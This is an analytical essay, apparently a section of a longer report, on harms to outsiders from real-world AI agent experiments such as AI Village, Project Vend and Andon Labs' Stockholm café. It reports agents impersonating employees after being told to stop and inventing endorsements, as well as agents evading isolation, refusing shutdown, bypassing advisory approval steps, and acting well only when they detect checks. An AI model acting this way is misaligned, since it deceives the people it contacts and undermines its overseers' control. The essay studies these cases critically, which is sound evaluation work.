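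The difference between suppliers and officials seems important. A supplier has chosen to deal with customers, including careless ones, and can refuse the next order. It hasn't necessarily agreed to deal with an AI, but it can protect itself once it knows it is dealing with one. Officials can't turn an applicant away for being careless, and the public pays for their time. Swedish labour authorities also inspected the café, which passed, according to Lichtenberg.

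According to Nextgov, the first line of Mona's job advertisement for the café said that an AI was hiring, and about 30 people chose to apply anyway. Luna hadn't told its applicants in San Francisco that an AI was hiring, so they couldn't make that choice.

### When the agents studied people

In September 2025 Sage gave the Village's agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that Sage stepped in because it worried the agents would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they didn't have.

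People use these promises to decide whether to take part. Someone might answer a survey only for the payment, or reveal something personal because they think their answers are confidential. People may also take a claim of ethics approval to mean that someone independent has checked the study for risks.

Sage sent the agents three messages to keep them from misleading people. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the agents were still promising confidentiality on the ninth day, although the Village publishes nearly everything they do. After a member of Sage's staff pointed this out, the agents removed the promise and warned participants that their answers would be public. GPT-5 had separately written a survey that promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but it never showed the survey to anyone.

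Opus 4.1 emailed more than 25 professors at leading American universities to recruit participants, with almost no success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a larger email campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up, and posted on Twitter. The agents' target was 126 participants, and 39 people took part.

The agents had meant to sort participants into 18 groups, using the last digit of their birth year, and show each group something different. They then discovered that they had asked for the digit but never created the groups, so every participant had answered the same questions and the agents had nothing to compare.

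If the survey took five minutes, the 39 participants spent a little over three hours on it in total. They had agreed to answer a survey, and Sage had removed the worst false promises. But they presumably also expected their answers to help with a study, and this study's design could not answer its question. An outside reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the missing groups before anyone took the survey.

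### How large were the harms?

The table sorts the effects by type. It includes the emails about Heifer and the puzzle game, but leaves out the organisers' own losses and the treatment of the café and shop staff.

| Type of effect | What happened | Documented size | Had the people agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Thank-you emails | Hundreds sent, perhaps a minute each to read | No |
| Time | Mona's applications, orders and corrections | One returned application, ten orders in 48 hours, repeated "EMERGENCY" emails | Suppliers had agreed to serve the café; officials had no choice |
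| Time | The agents' study | 39 survey responses, more than 25 professors emailed | Participants had, professors hadn't |
| False information | Emails about Heifer and the puzzle game | A few dozen delivered | No |
| False information | Emails to licensing officials under employees' names | Two employees impersonated | No |
| Money | Nothing reported | No known loss to an outsider | – |
| Distress | Reactions to the thank-you emails | Pike's public anger, two direct complaints | No |
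| Misplaced blame | Anger at Anthropic over Sage's experiment | A few online comments | No |

These harms are small. No outsider is known to have lost money or a job or been injured, and no one reports that a charity acted on the false claims about Heifer. The most serious harm is probably Mona's impersonation of its colleagues, because public officials rely on knowing who is responsible for an application.

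The table may miss some harms, because others hear of them only if a recipient complains. Pike has a large audience, and Willison searched the transcripts, but a supplier's employee who spent an afternoon sorting out Mona's orders might have told only a few colleagues.

Public databases of AI incidents don't help much in judging how serious an incident was. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns*, an AI-generated entry, classifies the café as an incident that harmed an employee's well-being and violated labour rights, but also includes the statement that "no direct harm has yet occurred".

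### How small costs add up

Writing a thoughtful thank-you letter usually takes longer than reading one, which limits how many such letters people get. An agent removes that limit because its owner can have it write hundreds of personal letters without spending any time on them.

The Village's agents were still slow. Opus took about 15 minutes for each of its emails on Christmas morning. At the Village's cost of roughly $8 per agent-hour, that is $2 an email, which would discourage most spammers. But Opus spent most of that time clicking through Gmail. Software that sends the text directly could do the same job in seconds, for far less money.

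Suppose 100,000 people each have an agent that sends 20 emails a day, and that each email takes a minute to read:

*100,000 × 20 = 2,000,000 emails a day*

*2,000,000 minutes ≈ 33,000 hours a day*

If the emails go to two million different people, each loses only a minute, and hardly anyone will complain. If the agents all pick from the same 10,000 well-known people, each of those people gets 200 emails a day and needs more than three hours to read them. The second case is plausible because agents built on similar models tend to pick the same names. After writing to Pike, Opus considered emailing Torvalds and Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript, next. Haiku had emailed both of them the day before.

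Something like this may already be happening outside experiments. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in emails that promote someone's project and appear to come from an agent told to find 500 writers and send each a customised message. He finds them worse than ordinary mass mailings because they are written to seem interested in the recipient. His evidence comes only from his own inbox, but he is the sort of person an agent with that instruction would choose.

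A few experiments add almost nothing to that total, and it would be unfair to hold Sage responsible for two million emails when its agents sent hundreds. But every sender behind such a total could truthfully say, as Binksmith did, that their own messages wasted very little time. A better test is whether it would be acceptable for everyone with an agent to do what Sage did.

### What research-ethics rules cover

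The main US rules for research on people are federal regulations called the Common Rule. They generally require a committee called an institutional review board to review a study before it begins. They also generally require researchers to get participants' informed consent. Researchers should tell participants what the study is for, what it involves, what the risks are, and that they can leave at any time.

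The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency carries out or pays for, if the agency has adopted the rule. Many universities apply similar standards to all their research. A company or non-profit that uses its own money generally doesn't have to follow the rule, though tests of products such as drugs and medical devices have their own rules. Some states go further, and Maryland extends the federal standards to privately funded research. In 2014, Facebook published a study in which it had altered what almost 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether this affected their mood. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

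Sage and Andon Labs therefore probably fall outside the rule unless they use federal money. Even if they do, the rule might not cover most of the people in the table. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and a human subject as a living person about whom the researcher obtains information. Sage was studying Opus, so Pike was not a subject. The police officer who returned Mona's sketch was not a subject either, since Andon Labs wanted to know what Mona would do. Research ethicists sometimes call such people bystanders, and the rules contain little about them.

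Sage's goal makes the Pike case slightly less clear. The agents were supposed to collect confirmation that each person appreciated the act, which is information about the person. But Sage used it to judge the agents, so a review board could reasonably have decided either way.

The 39 survey participants were much closer to being human subjects in the ordinary sense. If a university had run the survey with federal money, it might have been exempt from full review, as many low-risk surveys of adults are. Someone other than the researcher would normally have confirmed the exemption, and would probably have asked about the payment and the ethics approval. An agent can't take responsibility for a study, so Sage would have had to, and in effect it did so informally.

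A review board might even have allowed the thank-you emails. The Common Rule lets boards waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. The risk might count as minimal because unwanted emails are an ordinary part of life. Applying the rule to private experiments would protect participants from false promises, but it might do little for people who, like Rob Pike, are sent unwanted emails.

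AI researchers in general have been lax about ethical review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, found that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences collected new data from people, and fewer than a quarter of those reported an independent ethical review. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a very different experiment between November 2024 and March 2025. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They wanted to see whether the comments could change people's minds. The forum's members and moderators didn't know about the experiment until it was over.

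| | Zurich study | AI Village emails |
|---|---|---|
| Who was being studied | The forum's members | The agents |
| Did recipients know an AI was writing? | No | Yes |
| Did a person check each message first? | Yes | No |
| What the messages were for | Changing people's opinions | Thanking people |
| Had recipients agreed? | No | No |

The forum's members were clearly research subjects, and the study could work only if they didn't know what they were reading. This makes the lack of consent more serious than in the Village. Pike could see at once that a machine had written to him, and the message took a minute of his time and angered him. A forum member might have changed their mind on a political question without knowing that the person who persuaded them didn't exist.

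The Zurich team had people review every comment before it was posted, to keep out anything harmful or unethical. Willison later asked the same of Sage. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators made the study public, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

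Human review therefore isn't enough on its own. The Zurich reviewers checked individual comments for harmful content, but the main problem was that nobody had told the forum about the experiment. Someone at Sage who checked the thank-you emails only for errors could likewise have approved each one without asking whether strangers wanted to hear from the Village.

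## How did the organisers limit what the agents could do, and did the limits hold?

The organisers used four kinds of limit. They could make an action impossible, usually by leaving out the tool for it, or require a person's approval before the agent acted. They could also instruct the agent not to do something and rely on it to obey, or restrict who it could affect, for example by opening a shop to staff rather than the public.

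The differences between these limits matter most when an agent is confused or someone is trying to trick it. An agent without a working email tool can't email a stranger, even if it concludes that it should. An agent that has only been told not to email strangers may forget the instruction or be talked into an exception. Requiring approval is stronger than an instruction if the agent can't skip it and the approver has good judgement. Choosing who is affected doesn't improve the agent's behaviour, but its mistakes then affect people who know about the experiment and can complain to the organiser.

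| Experiment | What the agent couldn't do | What needed a person's approval | What it had instructions not to do | Who it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first shop | Email outsiders | Big purchases | Order far more than the shop could store | Staff of Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Project Vend, second version | Pay for anything | All purchases | Quote a price before checking it | Anthropic's staff, later a newsroom |
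| AI Village, since April 2026 | Spend the donations it raises | Contacting people unasked | Go ahead after a refusal | Anyone online |
| Alpha Arena | Use leverage above 20 | Nothing | Nothing reported | Other traders |
| HurumoAI | Keep working without paid credits | Unclear | Unclear | Ratliff, applicants, anyone the agents emailed |
| Project Deal | Complete an exchange without its owner | Nothing during the bargaining | Exceed its $100 budget | 69 employees who took part |
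| Andon Market and the café | Nothing reported | The one known dismissal | Use employees' names, after Mona had done so | Staff, suppliers, officials, the public |

The table leaves out refusals that came from a model's training, such as Claudius's refusal to sell drugs. The organisers benefited from those refusals but didn't control them.

### Project Vend's simulated email

Anthropic gave the first shop simulated email, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, so no real drinks company had to interpret Claudius's requests. The identity episode tested this arrangement, because with a working account Claudius could have approached rival restocking firms when it fell out with Andon Labs, or written to the police. Andon Labs later gave an agent real email at the Stockholm café, and its "EMERGENCY" messages reached suppliers. The agents and businesses were different, but the comparison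 suggests that the simulated email spared outsiders some trouble.

A technical limit protects outsiders only if the agents can't get around it. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during an evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face without permission, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR.

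Project Vend's arrangement also involved deceiving Claudius. It discovered at least part of the deception when it noticed that its "email" was really Slack. An agent that discovers one pretence may start to doubt other things, including whether its customers are real. The organisers could have told Claudius that Andon Labs handled all its orders. This would have protected outsiders just as well, because the tool couldn't reach them either way. But Claudius might then have treated Andon Labs as a friendly partner instead of a supplier it had to bargain with.

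Simulating email did not protect the customers, because they talked to Claudius on Slack. Claudius gave them a hallucinated Venmo account to pay and promised to make deliveries while wearing a blazer. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who knew what Claudius was and could ask the people running the project for help, but a stranger might have paid the wrong account.

### A person at the checkout

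In the second phase, Anthropic let Claudius use a web browser to compare real suppliers, but gave it no means of payment so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. This is a stronger limit than an instruction to ask first, because Claudius could not complete a purchase even if it failed to ask.

The check covered only what the shop bought, but many of the shop's worst decisions concerned what it sold or promised. Claudius could lower a price or issue a refund without buying anything. The onion contract and the security job also began as promises, and other employees had to stop them.

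Human approval did not guarantee sensible purchases either. A person already reviewed large purchases in the first phase, but Claudius still bought about 40 tungsten cubes. The reviewer may not have known that Claudius would sell them below cost, and the organisers wanted to see its mistakes anyway. A reviewer whose job is to prevent fraud or danger may reasonably approve an order that is only unwise.

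Claudius's boss, another agent called Seymour Cash, usually decided whether to approve discounts and other favours. It granted most of Claudius's requests, so a customer who had already persuaded Claudius was unlikely to be refused.

The restriction on payments seems to have loosened since then. Claudius completed a purchase before it saw Seymour's message, which suggests that it could by then place at least some orders itself.

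Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase. It added no new classifiers (programs that screen messages for signs of an attack) to protect Claudius from jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to do something its training should prevent. This made sense for an experiment meant to expose the model's weaknesses, and such defences might not have saved much money. A classifier that looks for requests for weapons or drugs would probably ignore a customer who says that a colleague got a better price.

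Without such defences, the shop relied heavily on its customers meaning no serious harm. Anthropic gave up some of that protection when it lent the shop to a newsroom it didn't control, where journalists emptied it. The damage was still limited to some stock and money, because the journalists were volunteers and nobody's livelihood depended on the machine.

### The Village starts with real accounts

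Sage gave the Village's agents far more access from the start, including real Google accounts. Binksmith explains that the agents also have a token through GitHub. The token, a kind of password for software, lets them publish websites with databases.

Real accounts carry risks even when an agent isn't trying to contact anyone in particular. In June 2025, Gemini accidentally posted its password on Twitter while looking for technical support, according to AI Digest's AI-written timeline. Anyone who saw the post could have tried to log in as Gemini.

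An early safeguard was the notice at the bottom of the agents' emails, which disclosed that the sender was an AI and warned recipients not to share anything they wanted to keep private. This was fairer to recipients than the approach taken with the Swedish licensing officials, who got email from an AI under an employee's name. However, recipients saw the notice only after spending time on the email, and it didn't warn them that the email might be wrong. A charity that read that Heifer had launched the benefits tool worldwide would have known that an AI was making the claim, but not that Heifer had turned the tool down.

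For most of 2025 Sage had no general rule against the agents writing to strangers. It introduced one only after the thank-you emails in December brought complaints.

### The rule of 26 December

Binksmith told Willison that Sage added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompt and also sent it to them as a message. The prompt matters because an agent sees it on every turn, whereas a chat message can disappear when the agent condenses its notes. Luna lost its employee handbook because the rules were only in its own memory.

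Binksmith had to extend the rule within 37 minutes. According to AI Digest's AI-written account, the agents gave up email and began preparing improvements to other people's software on GitHub. They would have submitted these as pull requests, which are proposed changes that the code's owner has to review. Binksmith told them not to send pull requests or post comments there either.

The first version of Sage's rule covered only email, so the agents hadn't broken it by opening pull requests. But an unwanted pull request can take much longer to deal with than a thank-you note, because the repository's owner has to read the code and decide whether it works.

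The agents stopped both times. Then a community member who had contacted Claude Opus 4.5 for an interview suggested a website where people could ask for help. The agents built one that afternoon, with consent checkboxes and a limit on how many requests it would accept. They asked Binksmith to approve it at 12:59 p.m. and kept checking their email for his answer. He didn't reply, so they wrote notes for the next session.

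This is good evidence that the agents would follow a clear rule on the day they received it, even when it stopped them from pursuing their goal. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave months later, with a new goal and nobody from Sage in the chat.

### Why an instruction is weak

Willison at first thought that telling the agents not to send email was a poor solution, because Sage could have disabled their Google accounts. Then he realised that an agent with open access to a computer could use a browser to register for a free webmail account, so Sage would need to tell the agents not to send email even if it disabled those accounts.

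Sage would have had to block more than webmail to make contact with strangers impossible, because an agent can also fill in a charity's contact form, post on a forum or leave a comment under someone's code. Blocking every site where a visitor can write something would have cut the agents off from much of the internet, and they could no longer have organised a park clean-up or run a shop.

A partial block would still have been useful. Sage could have set its mail system to hold any message to an address that had never written to the agent, which would have stopped emails from agents that forgot the rule. An agent would have had to open another account to get around the block, and that is a much clearer sign of a problem than a careless click on "Send". Many of the Village's agents had trouble opening accounts because websites suspected them of being bots. That made a workaround less likely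 in 2025, but it is a poor safeguard to rely on as agents improve.

An agent can also misjudge whether an instruction applies. For example, if it emails a charity and gets an automatic reply, it may conclude that the charity has now contacted it, so a second email isn't unsolicited. Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake when it treated Heifer's refusal as a review of its tool.

The clearest case of an instruction failing was at the café, where Mona impersonated a second employee after being told to stop. Mona may have thought the instruction applied to only one colleague, or the instruction may have dropped out of its context window. In either case, a system that locked the sender's name on every email would have prevented the second message.

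### How the approval tool works

In April 2026 Sage added a tool for requesting approval. An agent that wants to contact someone unasked, or post on a website meant for people, must first submit the recipient and the content. Someone at Sage then approves or denies the request based on whether the message would provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Binksmith says Sage introduced the tool because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it.

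In a made-up example, an agent is raising money for Doctors Without Borders, as the agents really were that month, and wants to post an appeal in a Reddit forum for nurses. It enters the forum as the recipient and submits this text: "We are AI agents raising money for Doctors Without Borders. Please donate on our page." Sage's reviewer has to ask how the post would benefit the nurses. It might help the charity's patients a great deal and increase the agent's fundraising total, but the nurses would only get another request for money. The reviewer should therefore deny the request, however good the cause.

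The agent might then find a nurse on the forum who has asked how to get an employer to match a donation. It could submit a short answer with instructions and mention the campaign in one line. This has a better chance because it answers a question someone asked. The reviewer would still need to check that the instructions were right.

Under this test, a reviewer would probably have stopped the thank-you note to Rob Pike, which was polite and accurate but offered him nothing he needed. The emails about Heifer are harder to judge because they described a free tool that a major charity had supposedly tested and adopted, which would be valuable information if true. A reviewer who didn't look up Heifer's reply might have approved the emails because of these false claims, so the test works only if the reviewer also checks the facts.

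That takes time. If Sage had spent five minutes on each of the roughly 300 emails that the Claude agents tried to send in two weeks of autumn 2025, the reviews would have taken

*300 × 5 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours*

and Sage now runs far more agents, so even a request that deserves approval may have to wait.

According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a bug in the tool lost all of the first day's requests, and approvals were slow after Tekofsky fixed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the agents had asked to promote their campaign on Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, and were still waiting for answers. Meanwhile, they posted where they already had permission, such as Twitter and the programmers' site DEV.

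### What approval adds, and what it leaves open

The main improvement is that agents no longer decide alone whether a stranger would welcome their message, a judgement they kept getting wrong. The tool also allows more than the December rule did, because an agent with something useful to offer can now ask to send it.

The approval tool doesn't block emails. If Sage denies a request, the software only prompts the agent not to go ahead. A Village agent can still send the message through its Gmail account or browser, so the approval step depends on the agent's obedience. In Anthropic's second shop, by contrast, Claudius needed a person because it had no way to pay. Sage could make the approval step harder to skip by having the tool send approved emails itself and blocking other emails to new addresses.

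Agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first. This is reasonable because someone who writes to an agent presumably wants an answer, but they haven't agreed to everything that may follow. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money to someone on the betting site Manifold Markets. AI Digest lists a post titled "The Ṁ5,000 Loan", in which the borrower bets the money on tennis and refuses to pay it back. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reports that other users then wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 with ways to settle the debt, and that it suspected one of them of trying to manipulate it. It isn't clear whether Sage approved the original contact or the lender wrote first, though a request to borrow from a stranger would have had trouble passing the value test.

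Contact with AI systems outside the Village is also exempt, but it can still take up people's time, because people often own the places where agents meet. In March 2026, before the approval tool existed, Sage asked the Village's agents to talk to outside agents. AI Digest reports that within half an hour they had opened more than 20 issues on other agent projects. An issue is a public message to a software project, and its maintainers may well have to read it.

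By Tekofsky's figures, Claude Opus left an average of about 56 comments for each of the 3,366 posts on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. Whoever runs ClawPrint had to store them all, and other writers had to search through them to find a reply. Sage could keep the exemption for private conversations between agents and still limit how much they post on other people's sites.

The agents can also mislead people through their own websites. During the 2026 fundraiser, a supporter called Minuteandone complained that the campaign's thank-you letter generator felt like lying, because the letters didn't come from the agents and weren't personal. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents fixed the problems the supporter pointed out. A check on outgoing messages would not have caught the generator, because visitors came to the page themselves.

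A much firmer limit in the fundraiser kept the agents from spending donations, even if they misunderstood their instructions. The money went to Doctors Without Borders through outside payment services, and the agents never held it. They could still write a misleading appeal.

### Did the Village's rules hold?

There is no known repeat of December's wave of unwanted emails. Some agents, including the GPT-5.6 agents with their self-imposed rules, have become more careful than Sage asked them to be. During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. Too much caution bothers strangers less than too little, but it also means that fewer emails aren't necessarily a sign that agents have become better at telling useful messages from nuisances.

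Sage also takes precautions that don't depend on the approval tool. According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, Sage always runs the agents with safeguards against hacking, and their prompt includes the address of a help desk where they can reach its staff. The help desk is only useful if an agent believes the reply, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the one it got when it thought it was trapped.

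Binksmith doesn't say how many requests Sage has received or denied, or how often agents contacted people without asking. Public complaints would reveal only the worst cases. For a better answer, a researcher could use the transcripts to list every email an agent has sent to a new address since April 2026, remove the replies and the messages to other AIs, and check how many of the rest Sage had approved.

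## Are the organisers' reasons for using the real world good ones?

Limits on email and spending would matter much less if the agents only ever dealt with simulated people. The organisers have decided against that. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Agents will soon act widely in the economy, whether or not anyone studies them first.
2. Simulations miss situations that their designers didn't imagine.
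3. Failures are cheap now, while agents are few and weak, and will cost more later.
4. The public learns more from watching an agent work than from reading its test scores.

Anthropic relies mainly on the second premise. It wrote that simulations "only get you so far", and that Project Vend had exposed it to "the sheer variety of unexpected situations" an autonomous AI can get into. It also wanted to know whether models can work for days or weeks without help, because much of their economic value depends on that ability.

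Andon Labs stresses the first and third reasons. It says it wants to "expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm". Its founders say in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that "this future is coming regardless" and that they would rather run such a shop first, while monitoring every interaction.

Sage cares most about the fourth reason. Tekofsky writes that we can't learn from ordinary benchmarks "what happens when you give an AI agent a computer" and an open-ended goal. She also wants a broad audience to be able to follow the results. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo called the project a "qualitative benchmark".

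Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify emailing Rob Pike. They support testing agents on real people, but involving people who haven't agreed to it is justified only if the organiser couldn't have learned the same things from simulated people or volunteers.

### Is this future coming, and are failures cheap now?

The first premise is plausible, though the founders' forecasts add little support. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson told executives AI could replace the people in a vending business now, in a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and in health care in perhaps five. He gave these as rough guesses, but the argument can hold even if they are wrong, because companies may adopt agents that do a job badly if the agents are cheap enough.

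"Coming regardless" is a weak defence of any particular experiment, because anyone who opens an AI-run café can say it, and each café helps the prediction come true. In 2025, a commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village* worried that if the Village took off, it would probably inspire "marginal copycats that won't be at all safety-minded", and that AI companies could use such tests to make their models more capable. A supporter of the project replied that they were taking "a leap of faith in humanity" and hoped a better-informed public would do more good than harm.

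An incident at one of Andon Labs' office vending machines shows that a failure can cost little if the orders can be cancelled. In 2025 the machine's agent announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that it had promised goods that would cost $493,345 in return for $40. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

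Hardly anyone lost anything, but this had little to do with how early the failure came. The agent couldn't buy a car without a person completing the purchase, and the machine stood in the office of a technology company, where people knew they were playing with an experiment. If a shop on a public street sold $50,000 of credit, its customers might expect to spend it. Andon Labs has since opened a public shop, where failures cost more. By late April 2026, Luna, the agent running it, had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026).

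Early failures are also worth having only if they help someone prevent later ones, which they sometimes do. In one of the offices, people made a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs discovered that its software had been showing the agent only people's names, so the agent couldn't tell apart two users with the same name. No MacBook changed hands, because a person still had to place the order. Andon Labs learned about a real flaw with almost no harm done, and everyone involved was in the office.

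### What had simulations missed?

The table lists eight findings from the experiments and shows who had to be involved for the organisers to discover each one. It compares the experiments with the original Vending-Bench.

| Finding | Had Vending-Bench already shown it? | Would willing participants have been enough? | Were outsiders needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long breakdowns that start with a small mistake | Yes | Yes, Claudius had its identity episode among office staff | No |
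| Discounts for anyone who argues | No, a formula simulated the customers | Yes | No |
| Obeying forged documents and false identities | No | Yes, journalists and office staff did the forging | No |
| Invented endorsements in promotional emails | No, though a later version caught models lying to suppliers | Yes, volunteers could have played the charities | No |
| False beliefs spreading between agents | No, one agent made nearly all the decisions | Yes, the agents could have done this with no one else involved | No |
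| Granting employees whatever they ask for | No | Partly, since a volunteer doesn't depend on the wages | No, but real employees helped |
| Websites suspending agents | No | No | Yes, the websites' owners |
| Strangers' anger at being thanked by a machine | No | No, a volunteer has already agreed to the contact | Yes |

Vending-Bench had clearly shown only the first of these, so the organisers are right that their simulation missed a lot. Some of the gaps were obvious in advance, because it simulated customers with a formula and real customers can ask for discounts. Others would have been hard to foresee, such as the agent running the vending machine offering a job to an employee who reported shoplifters.

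Sage wasn't looking for invented endorsements when it asked the agents to reduce poverty, and found them only because the agents were free to choose their methods. The suggestion that volunteers could have played the charities is therefore easier to make in hindsight. But volunteers can surprise an agent as well as strangers can, and nearly everything odd in Project Vend came from staff who knew about the experiment. So the second premise is a good reason to use real people instead of formulas, but a much weaker reason to use strangers.

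Some findings that involved outsiders would have been just as clear without them. Mona put a colleague's name on its email to the alcohol licensing officials before any of them had read it. A member of Andon Labs' staff could have played the officials, and the deception would have looked the same.

Outsiders are hardest to replace when an organiser wants to know how an institution will respond. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and try to get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. Volunteers standing in for Apple's reviewers could not have shown that Apple would approve the app despite both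 problems.

Kapoor and colleagues, who include Tekofsky, also kept the burden on Apple small. In both rehearsals they stopped before submitting anything, to avoid adding to Apple's queue. Four weeks before publishing, they told Apple what they had found. Apple's staff had to review one unnecessary app, but in return they got a warning that agents might soon submit a great many. The charities emailed about Heifer got nothing comparable.

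Models can also recognise a simulation, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. Petersson has noted that OpenAI's system tells GPT-5 today's date. If it is August but the simulated shop has reached next March, the model has a strong hint that the shop isn't real. Real shops avoid that contradiction, but a model may still doubt they are real, since Gemini 3 Pro took the real internet for a simulation. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it. They reasoned that an agent that gets an app published has shown it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. That reasoning holds for tests of ability but not of honesty, because an agent may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking.

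The organisers also argue that using the real world can be cheaper than building a convincing imitation, which takes a lot of engineering. This is probably true for them, but part of the saving comes from suppliers and officials who write the realistic replies for free.

### How much can one run establish?

Tekofsky calls the Village a "field experiment" and compares it to doing anthropology in a real village. The anthropology comparison fits better, because a field experiment in the social sciences normally has a comparison group and the Village usually has none.

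The Village also normally runs one copy of each model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the model's training from those of its accumulated notes. Sage has also changed the models, instructions and tools, and it removes agents that can't use the tools or keep disrupting the others. Grok 4 left because it couldn't call the tools correctly, and o3 left after months of spreading false information. These removals make the group look better over time even if no individual model improves, so the Village's apparent progress in truthfulness may be partly due to o3's departure.

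Andon Labs reports that people tried to trick the agent several times a day at most of the vending machines, and concedes that this may make the tests somewhat less realistic. These pranks made the agents look worse than they would have in a quiet office. Andon's own staff and kinder customers made the agents look better by reminding them that they were supposed to make money, which helped keep them on track. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no way to correct for them.

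Kapoor and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind can't cleanly rank models. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Repeating the test later doesn't solve this, because the world will have changed and the agent may find accounts of the first attempt online.

Organisers can sometimes rerun an experiment with one condition changed and compare the results. When the Village's agents competed to finish as many computer games as they could, they announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. Sage reran the contest without shared information, and the agents stuck with whatever game they had started. This gave Sage some confidence that the chat had caused the switching, which it couldn't have learned from the original contest alone.

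Without comparisons, the experiments mostly provide what Tekofsky calls existence proofs. A single case can refute a claim that something never happens, but a clean record proves much less than it seems to. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had refused to be shut down. It had seven machines. Suppose each had a 35% chance of producing such a refusal, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none would still be

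*(1 − 0.35)⁷ ≈ 5%*

so seven clean machines can't rule out a problem that would affect a third of them. In fact they say even less than this, because the machines shared much of the same software.

The following year, a member of *Fortune*'s staff asked Vendo, the agent that was buying supplies for the magazine's conference, to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Vendo refused. This shows that an agent can refuse such a request, but not that it would resist its owner, because the person asking had no authority over it and an agent that shut down whenever a customer told it to would be useless.

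A single case showing that a failure can happen is more useful when the logs show how it happened. The Heifer case would be a curiosity if Sage had only the final emails, but it also had Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and the later messages, so it could trace how a polite rejection turned into a worldwide launch. Other researchers can look for the same steps elsewhere and count them. A single success is also informative. Apple can learn from one published app that an agent can get through its review, but can learn little about how many of the next hundred would.

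### Public education or publicity?

The fourth premise has the least evidence. No organiser has published a test of what people learn from watching. Sage could test whether viewers get better at predicting which tasks an agent will complete after following the Village for a month. They might get worse. Funny incidents spread the furthest, and anyone who read only the headlines about Luna would think it had fired someone on its own initiative. But a charity worker would never have learned from a benchmark score of 41% that an agent might invent an endorsement.

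Barmann is harsher about Andon Market, which he says has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs. He admits that writing about the stunt helps promote it. After the email to Pike, Gizmodo was similarly scornful of the Village and of Binksmith's "breezy" defence of it.

Andon Labs benefits from attention. In a job advertisement on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that has backed it, the company calls the first vending machine "a huge hit" and says the Vending-Bench paper got almost a million views. It also says it is building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", so a working shop would also be a product demonstration. Petersson has advised large companies to test how close they are to being replaceable, which is the kind of question his company studies.

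The other organisers have interests too. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and a story in which the model starts out clumsy but improves makes the company look candid and its product look promising. Sage is a non-profit, but it needs donors, and it also needs an audience because its experiment is partly meant to be watched.

Petersson told Good Morning America that Andon Labs is acting early to show what the models can do and to find failures that developers may want to remove. He also said, "Part of why we're doing this is to start this discussion." He denies wanting to prove that AI should run every shop. Luna also defended the project in *On Running a Real Business*, writing that Andon Labs could have given it a simulation but chose a "real lease, real employees, real consequences". This summarises the case well, but Luna's endorsement is not evidence for it, because Luna's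 job was to promote the shop.

If one goal is to start a discussion, publicity is part of the method, so an organiser's seeking it proves little about whether their reasons are good. The findings can also be true and still be good advertising. All three organisers have published failures that made them look foolish.

The charge is stronger when applied to the choice of experiments. Running the same shop twenty times, with changes to the agent's memory, would teach researchers more about why agents fail than running one café would, but it would not attract television coverage. At about $8 per agent-hour, one month's rent for Andon Market ($7,500) would pay for roughly 940 hours of repeated trials. Publicity can also affect which incidents outsiders hear about. Sage has largely addressed this problem by opening its transcripts to researchers, whereas Andon Labs' 2025 safety report contains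 only selected excerpts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend releasing the full logs, and they released their own.

### Simulated recipients and replays

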